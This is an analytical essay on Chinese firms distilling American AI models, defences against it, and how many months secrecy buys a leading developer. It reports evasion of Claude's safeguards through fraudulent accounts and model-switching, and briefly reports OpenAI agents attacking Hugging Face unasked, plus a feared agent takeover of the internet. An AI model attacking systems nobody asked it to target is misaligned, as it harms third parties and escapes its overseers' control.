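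The 800,000 examples are probably the ones DeepSeek made with R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek used about that many to train student models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If these are the same examples, the teacher was DeepSeek's own model, so the result shows how well distillation can work but not how much DeepSeek took from American companies.

A better-documented comparison uses a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone and distilled another from R1. The first solved 47 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, and the second solved 72.6 percent. *DAPO* (2025) reports 50 percent with an improved version of the reinforcement learning approach. But *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning.

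Some student models need few examples. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, and it beat o1-preview by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics, according to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025). *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's distilled models with student models of equal size trained on the same 1,000 examples.

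| Size of student | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, about 800,000 examples | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, about 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 74.0% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| 14 billion weights | 79.4% | 90.4% | 23.3% | 58.6% |
| 32 billion weights | 87.0% | 91.4% | 36.7% | 83.3% |

On MATH, the easier test, the largest student did almost as well with 1,000 examples as with 800,000. On AIME, it solved fewer than half as many problems with the smaller set as with the larger one. The AIME figures are noisy because a year's competition has only 30 problems, and DeepSeek reports 72.6 percent for the largest distilled model instead of 83.3, but the differences are too large to be mostly noise. A few examples seem to be enough to bring out abilities that a large pretrained model already has, while harder problems take far more examples.

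Smaller students also lose more of the larger model's ability. In Epoch AI's table, the AIME score falls from 72.6 percent for the student with 32 billion weights to 28.9 percent for the one with 1.5 billion. Epoch warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but be weaker in general. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

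### What American companies and agencies allege

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a question and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House of Representatives committee that month, according to Just Security.

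The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
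| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These five campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million a day, enough to match the February total in under a week. Better detection may explain some of the increase since February.

Some exchanges did not become training examples. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check them against its records.

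The US government made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, gave more details in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and claim that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' AI development and argue that it makes development much faster and cheaper.

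The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, the model R1 is built on. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, so it cannot have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3.

In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In November 2024, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and making 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

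This is strong evidence that distillation from American models is common in China, because it doesn't depend on an American company's records. But the examples Reuters describes are much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges, and they were published openly. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors.

China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast. The ministry said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards", and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the claims as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman credited China's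 progress to its own technological strength. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. A US official told Reuters that, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

### How much of the speed comes from distillation

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington has estimated that the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times, which reports his estimate, puts the present lag at three to six months, so distillation may be saving Chinese companies nearly that much time.

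Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less compute, though it calls the evidence patchy. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper bound on how much distillation helped.

OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that saves a factor *f* in compute saves about

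months = 12 × ln(*f*) / ln(4)

A factor of 2 corresponds to six months, and a factor of 3 to nine and a half. Khan's estimate implies a factor of between 1.4 and 2, somewhat below Epoch's "several times". The conversion is crude because it treats compute as the only difference between the companies, but it makes a saving of a few months seem reasonable.

People disagree about how important distillation is. The US official who described the Chengdu meeting said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks several other factors are at least as important, including Chinese innovation.

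R1 is the best evidence for Toner's view. DeepSeek had published the algorithm behind it before OpenAI released o1. Its researchers trained a small Qwen model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so Alibaba could not have trained it on o1's reasoning. The model still developed advanced reasoning strategies through reinforcement learning. American models may have improved R1, but DeepSeek had a working technique of its own.

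The case that distillation helped is stronger for the Chinese models of 2026, because the alleged campaigns were much larger by then. The work that distillation saves also required more compute. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, since a model can also learn such answers from web pages, as DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged. Better evidence comes from Chinese academics, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, who found that Chinese models had been distilled from Western ones. But detecting distillation does not show how many months it saved.

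The closest thing to an experiment comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that ByteDance would not distil other companies' models. He admitted that the policy was making the company fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. ByteDance differs from its rivals in many other ways, and his remarks come from a Chinese blog's paraphrase. Still, he had little reason to exaggerate the harm done by his own policy.

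Distillation probably saves Chinese companies some months, as Khan estimates. But it can't explain all of their progress, and it explains less of R1 than of the models released in 2026.

### Hiding the reasoning

The simplest defence is to give customers less to copy. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000, so it teaches a student model very little about how to solve the next one. The reasoning behind that answer can run to thousands of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, or about 5,000 for each of 800,000 examples.

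Claude now gives users only a summary of its reasoning, and OpenAI similarly hid o1's reasoning. This makes the answers less useful to a rival, but the Shanghai researchers still thought o1's were worth collecting. Anthropic also says that some Chinese companies extracted reasoning it had tried to hide.

Anthropic therefore added more defences in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October it claimed that these defences had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Automatic filters block suspicious requests, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

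The difference between a 90 percent cut and a 99 percent cut matters a great deal. Applied to the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report, a 90 percent cut would leave 19 million, more than the 16 million Anthropic complained about in February. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.9 million, still more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, though matching a frontier model across many subjects takes far more. These figures are only a rough guide, because Anthropic measured the cut in reasoning data, not in exchanges.

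Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results for Anthropic's defences against copying rest on the company's internal evaluations. Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold. If they hold, companies that rely on distillation may struggle to maintain their progress, as the White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April, according to Axios.

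The new restrictions also cause problems for ordinary customers. Anthropic says its false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, but even at 0.1 percent, 100,000 out of 100 million harmless requests would be wrongly blocked. Some developers have had to change their software to work with the restrictions.

The American agencies go further and recommend that companies alter their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes advice to move suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A legitimate customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers and might never find out why. Toner warns that measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive.

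### Selling only to selected customers

A company can also refuse to sell its best model to the public. Anthropic has restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and reports that it has not observed any attempt to distil either one. It might have missed an attempt, but distilling a model is much harder for a rival that can't sign up as a customer.

A rival that relies on distillation cannot start until it has access to the model, but it can then start almost at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. Restricting release can therefore lengthen S in the lag formula for a distiller by as long as the restriction lasts. It does much less to slow a rival that is developing the same capability itself, especially if the company has already announced what its model can do.

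Restrictions also work less well when another company sells a similar model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, the strongest model Anthropic sells to the public, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. American companies share some information about such campaigns, but Toner has heard that their lawyers advise them to limit this because it might break antitrust law. She wants the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows.

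### What withholding costs

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's new defences might cost it about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, but does not explain where this figure comes from. Anthropic has acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

For a company whose revenue pays for its chips, a loss of revenue can also slow down its research. Suppose its compute would normally grow fourfold a year, and that losing a share of its revenue costs it the same share of its compute. The formula that converts compute into months then gives these delays:

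| Share of revenue lost | Delay in the company's own compute growth |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | about 2 weeks |
| 7 percent | just under 3 weeks |
| 50 percent (invented) | 6 months |

The defences look worthwhile if they delay Anthropic by two or three weeks and its rivals by several months. Refusing to sell a model that would have brought in half of the company's revenue looks much worse, since it could delay Anthropic as much as its rivals. The estimated delays from lost revenue are probably too long, because investors also pay for chips, and a company with fewer customers to serve can use more of its chips for research. But the table shows why a company might block distillers and still sell its best model to everyone else.

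Customers who can't buy the best American model may buy a Chinese one instead, which would help pay for a rival's next model. The Associated Press reports that models such as Kimi K3 have been gaining users in the United States, and some people see them as cheaper and more efficient.

Cutting off distillation could also push Chinese companies to become more independent. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original research, and some Chinese executives fear that it will keep their country permanently in second place. Zhang reportedly thinks distillation can keep narrowing the gap but is unlikely to put a company ahead. ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a while because it has other income. If its strategy works, it will have techniques of its own that American companies can't take away by closing an account.

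## How much time secrecy could buy an AI developer

An AI company could try to slow its rivals by blocking distillation of its models, ending publication of its research, telling each employee less, making it harder for employees to leave, or hiding a new capability altogether. How many months these measures would delay a rival depends on what the rival lacks.

The table estimates the lag for three pairs of rivals as S + max(L, M) + B, where S is the delay before the rival starts, L is the time to learn the method, M is the time to get the materials, and B is the time to build and test. All the numbers are guesses, though the totals in the first, third and fourth rows roughly fit published measurements or estimates.

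| Leader and rival | S | L | M | B | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two US companies with similar chips | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The same, with strict secrecy about the method | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| A US company and a Chinese company | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| The same, without distillation | 0 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| The same, without distillation and with strict secrecy about the method | 0 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
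| A closed US state project and a Chinese company | 3 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 18 |

### Two American companies with similar chips

When OpenAI finds a new technique, Google already has the chips to use it, so how soon Google can follow depends on how long it takes to learn the technique. Google released a reasoning model 98 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the three months in the first row is based on that gap.

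Techniques spread between American companies mainly through job moves and gossip. If OpenAI could stop both, Google would have to find the technique itself. The six-month guess assumes that one team would need two years on average and that four rivals are searching independently. By the earlier formula, one of them would succeed after an average of 24 / 4 = 6 months. Strict secrecy would then add five months to the lag.

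Hiding the technique's existence would also lengthen S, as it may have done with o1, but only until OpenAI sells a model that shows what the technique can do.

### An American company and a Chinese one

Chips are the main limit on the Chinese company. ChinaTalk describes an estimate of their effect by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculated that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

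The 13 months can be checked with other figures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better techniques roughly triple what developers get from the same compute each year, while the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. Together, these make "effective compute" grow about 15-fold a year. An advantage of a factor *f* is then worth

months = 12 × ln(*f*) / ln(15)

or just over 12 months for a factor of 16. The earlier conversion, based on OpenAI's chips alone, gives longer times because it leaves out improvements in technique.

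Distillation shortens M by saving compute, so removing it adds six months in the table. Saif Khan's estimate, reported in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, implies a little less. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese companies gain somewhat more than 6.5 months from following American ones, partly because they can wait and buy training data and practice tasks for much less than American companies first paid. An American company can't prevent those purchases by keeping its own secrets, because outside suppliers sell the data and tasks.

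Preventing researchers from moving between American and Chinese employers would probably buy little time, because few of them move. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions six years later. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much. But a few researchers have gone back to China, including the head of Moonshot, and one person can bring a valuable idea.

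### A closed state project

A closed project would not sell or publish anything, so a Chinese company would have no answers to distil and no papers to read. The table gives a year as a guess for how long the company would need to learn the method. Learning would then take longer than getting chips, so it would limit how fast the company could catch up.

Hiding the project's existence would probably add less. A source told AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The launch prompted DeepSeek to start, much as Hiroshima prompted Stalin's crash programme. But Chinese companies are now working on the same kinds of models anyway. A very large project would also be hard to hide, because analysts already estimate the size of individual data centres. The table therefore allows only three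 months for S.

The guess of a year for L also depends on no private company finding the technique. If OpenAI and Google kept selling their models, one of them might find it within months, and Chinese companies could distil the resulting model. To prevent this, the government would have to take over the leading companies or restrict what they sell.

Isolating an AI project to keep it secret could drive away the researchers it needs. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes Dean Ball, a policy researcher, as saying that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup" instead. Physicists who disliked living at Los Alamos during the war had fewer alternatives.

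Sebastian Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes a milder plan in which the Pentagon would place liaison staff inside AI companies. When these staff see a breakthrough coming, the company would give the military exclusive access to the model for a time before releasing it. This would delay distillers by that long, and the company would lose only the sales it could have made in that time.

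### Does secrecy matter more between equals?

In the table, strict secrecy adds five months to the time each rival needs to learn the method. This lengthens the American rival's lag by five months but doesn't change the Chinese rival's, because that company is still waiting for chips, much as Britain had to wait for plutonium. Secrecy about a method could therefore matter more between AI companies with equal chips than it did when plutonium was the obstacle.

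However, this result assumes that learning and materials are separate, and many training techniques save compute. Suppose an American company hides a technique that makes training three times as efficient. A rival without it needs three times as much compute to get the same result, which puts it about five months behind by the formula above. The delay is the same for an American or a Chinese rival, but the Chinese company would find it harder to make up the difference by buying chips. Secrecy about compute-saving techniques may therefore matter at least as much against a rival that is short of chips.

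The reasoning models of 2024 don't fit the table neatly either. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than Google but previewed its reasoning model 29 days before Google did, so chips can't have been DeepSeek's main obstacle, at least to reaching the level of o1-preview.

The result holds best for a technique that gives models an ability that more chips would not. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* makes a related point about the "scaling hypothesis", the view that today's techniques would eventually produce transformative AI if developers built large enough models. If that is right, neither stealing ideas about algorithms nor hiding them would make much difference.

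Even between equals, there may not be many months to gain, because a rival with enough researchers will probably find the technique before long.

### What a lead of some months is worth

A lead in months can be converted into a difference in ability. One measure is the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. A leader who is *m* months ahead can then complete tasks longer by a factor of

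2^(*m* / 4)

The last column of the table shows what this means when the rival's model can complete tasks that take a person eight hours.

| Lead | Doublings | Factor | Leader's task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 | 13 hours |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 | 23 hours |
| 9 months | 2.25 | 4.8 | 38 hours |
| 13 months | 3.25 | 9.5 | 76 hours |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 | 512 hours |

If a rival's model can do one working day's work, the model of a developer with a six-month lead could do almost three days' work. With a nine-month lead, the gap that Tom's Hardware projected, the leader's model could do about a week's work.

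The last row is the top of a range from Anthropic, which published two scenarios for 2028. In one, according to The Decoder, the United States tightens controls on chips and cloud access and cracks down on distillation, and its models end up 12 to 24 months ahead. Anthropic would benefit from all of these measures. Most of the lead would come from limiting chips and copying, not from keeping techniques secret.

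The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, much longer than any of these leads. But the United States had made only four nuclear devices by August 1945, and it used three of them within a month. Its stockpile was still small in the spring of 1948, so the length of the monopoly does not show how much the United States could have done with it. The monopoly still had some effect, since Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion before he had his own bomb because he feared American intervention.

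AI's nearest equivalent to a nuclear stockpile is the compute available to run copies of a model. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

The ability to do longer tasks does not translate directly into power either. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Elbaum, who wants the Pentagon to protect its head start, agrees that access to the best models is not enough, because the armed forces must also integrate, test and deploy them. If that takes a year,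 a rival six months behind could have an equally good model before the leader's is in use.

According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said of the American lead that "every month counts". Whether each month does count depends on what the leader wants to finish before the rival catches up. Suppose a new model finds many flaws in widely used software. If repairing the most serious ones takes three months, a six-month lead is enough and three more months add little. If the repairs take a year, even a nine-month lead is too short to finish them, though each extra month leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to use.

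### How large a lead is enough?

Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. In a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Qian quotes, he warns that if the United States slows by more than its lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room" to make AI safer.

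He doesn't think time is always valuable. He thought the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

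In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei also worries that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a few months of preparation could matter a great deal.

Secrecy about techniques is unlikely to provide a year or two by itself, since it adds at most five months in the first five rows of the table. But the United States may be able to slow down by more than its lead. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies hold back new models for six more months, Chinese companies will have about six months' less progress to copy, so the gap may hardly change. This works only while Chinese companies depend on copying. Cutting off distillation would widen the lead at first, but China's progress would then depend less on America's,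 so American restraint would slow China down less.

Parrack also thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind, but mainly because of its chips. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good AI. But he calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and techniques. He wants companies to use the extra time to improve their security.

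In December 2026 Qian pointed out that nobody in this debate has said how large a lead they want. People in Washington had said that tighter controls on China would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but when Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer. Their policies imply that a larger lead is always better. If so, no lead will ever be enough, and "get ahead first" will always be an argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

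Qian thinks the difficulty is partly psychological. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in tests, but people still worry that some other advantage, such as generating about twice as much electricity as the United States, will soon let China catch up. Qian replies that China lacks the advanced chips to turn that electricity into useful computing, and that a slowdown in America would not change this.

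One way to answer Qian would be to start from the work that a lead is supposed to allow:

lead needed = time the safety work takes + a margin for error

The margin would have to be several months, because estimates of the current lag differ by that much. Amodei's "year or two" comes closest to a figure for how large a lead over China would be enough, but he presents it as the time he would like before AI becomes critically dangerous.

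### The case for locking down the companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for strict secrecy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected American companies to be years ahead of China if they could keep their secrets, and he thought those secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. By the formula above, that advantage amounts to about 10 to 20 months.

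He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making AI safe, whereas one or two months would mean a reckless race. He also thought the work was urgent, because the companies were already developing the techniques behind the next generation of AI, and protecting the finished models later would not help if those techniques had already leaked.

Aschenbrenner thought such secrets could be kept. People in quantitative trading, where firms use mathematical models to trade, had told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy a firm's advantage, yet those firms keep their secrets. Thousands of people had access to AI companies' most important secrets, but he thought only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

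He also responded to the concern that security would slow research. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone may lose to its competitors, so none wants to go first. But if all American companies accept it, they keep 90 percent of their speed, which he thought was much better than letting China steal everything they discover.

His forecast is hard to judge. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. The average gap since then has been months, as he expected if the companies failed to improve their security. But DeepSeek had published the algorithm it later used for R1 before his essays came out, so better security at OpenAI could not have kept that algorithm from China. Trading firms are also an imperfect comparison, since they don't have to sell their rivals access to the models that make them money.

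The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that secrecy does much to stop nuclear proliferation, and his account of the Manhattan Project helps explain why. If building a bomb is mostly industrial work, a rival that learns the science still has most of the work to do. The same argument applies to a Chinese company that is short of chips, but not to an American company that already has them.

His warning that systems of secrecy are hard to remove also applies to AI. If AI techniques were "born classified", as American nuclear weapons information is, the law could remain in force long after the techniques had become common knowledge.

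### What strict secrecy costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for training techniques, each meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Typical measures | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and common industry practice | Very little extra burden |
| 3 | Formal rules for classifying data, programmes to detect disloyal employees, separated networks, checks on suppliers | More substantial, but probably manageable for an ordinary company |
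| 4 and 5 | Isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the whole organisation works, and may require government help |

The researchers think the leading companies may already do most of what levels 1 and 2 require and could start on level 3 today. They leave each company to decide whether the upper levels are worth adopting.

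Those levels may restrict work more when the secret is a technique than when it is a model's weights. Sella Nevo, who led an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most employees don't need to read the best model's weights. But the newer RAND report, which he co-wrote, points out that techniques are more widely spread than weights, so protecting them takes broader limits on everyday work.

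Vetting would be especially difficult. A standard government background check can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. AI Frontiers suggests that many of the people a closed project would want to hire might be impossible to clear.

The loss from a slowdown also adds up over time. At 10 percent, a company loses 1.2 months of progress a year. In the table, secrecy adds five months to its lead over an American rival, but that gain doesn't grow from year to year. If the rival doesn't slow down too, a 10 percent slowdown cancels the gain after about four years, and a 30 percent slowdown cancels it after 17 months. A rival that mostly copies the leader would slow down as well, so the leader would lose less of its lead.

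Strict secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will give independent evaluators lasting access much like that of employees, so they can examine its training methods as well as its finished models. The upper RAND levels are meant to reduce the number of people with such access. A company could vet its evaluators, but each one would still be another person who might leak a secret.

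*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy could increase the risks from AI by making the systems more opaque. Harsh security could also drive scientists away from the more conscientious projects. But the essay notes that spying is dangerous too, because it shrinks the leader's margin for safety work and makes competitors more hostile. It doesn't settle whether secrecy or spying is the greater danger.

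### How secrecy can help risky research

Secrecy doesn't always slow research down. Secretive agencies such as the CIA have produced radical inventions, even though scholars broadly agree that organisations innovate more when colleagues share ideas freely. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) notes this contrast and uses a model of a government researcher and a manager to explain it.

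The researcher has a promising but controversial idea that needs a small trial. In an open agency the manager must approve the trial and take much of the blame if it goes wrong. In a secret agency, the researcher can run it without telling the manager, who can then truthfully claim not to have known. Some invented numbers show how this changes the outcome:

| | Expected benefit to each | Cost to manager | Cost to researcher | Outcome |
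|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency | 5 | 6 | 2 | The manager refuses |
| Secret agency | 5 | 4 | 4 | The trial goes ahead |

The total cost is the same, but secrecy splits it so that both people expect to gain. The manager would choose not to look even if looking were free, because anyone who knew about the trial would have to stop it. This can happen even when the manager and the researcher want exactly the same things.

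Joseph and Poznansky use the model to explain CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt at mind control. Secrecy helped both get started, and the exposure of MKULTRA in the 1970s influenced oversight of American intelligence for decades.

A closed state AI project might therefore try bold techniques that an open agency would reject, while its managers avoided asking about dangerous experiments. Better monitoring tools would not help if those managers preferred not to know. The theory fits private companies less well because they worry more about money than political blame.

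### When AI systems do the research

Amodei says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know how a technique works.

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is

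1 − 0.999^*n*

or about 86 percent for 2,000 people and 5 percent for 50. AI systems also can't accept a job at a rival company.

Model weights can be stolen, however. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could then automate its own research immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make a model. Companies would then have to worry less about what their employees say and more about a single set of files, which would be easier to guard than conversations but much worse to lose.

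Faster research could also make each month of a lead matter more. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every two months instead of four, a six-month lead would equal three doublings, or a factor of eight, instead of 1.5 doublings. But the rival's research might speed up too. If the rival learned twice as fast, and took half as long to get chips and train models, the six-month lead would shrink to three months, which would again equal 1.5 doublings.

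The lead grows only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the rival's. Parrack estimates that the American company would do as much research each month as its Chinese rival does in 1.9 months. After a year, its lead would have grown by almost 11 months of the rival's work, if its discoveries didn't leak.
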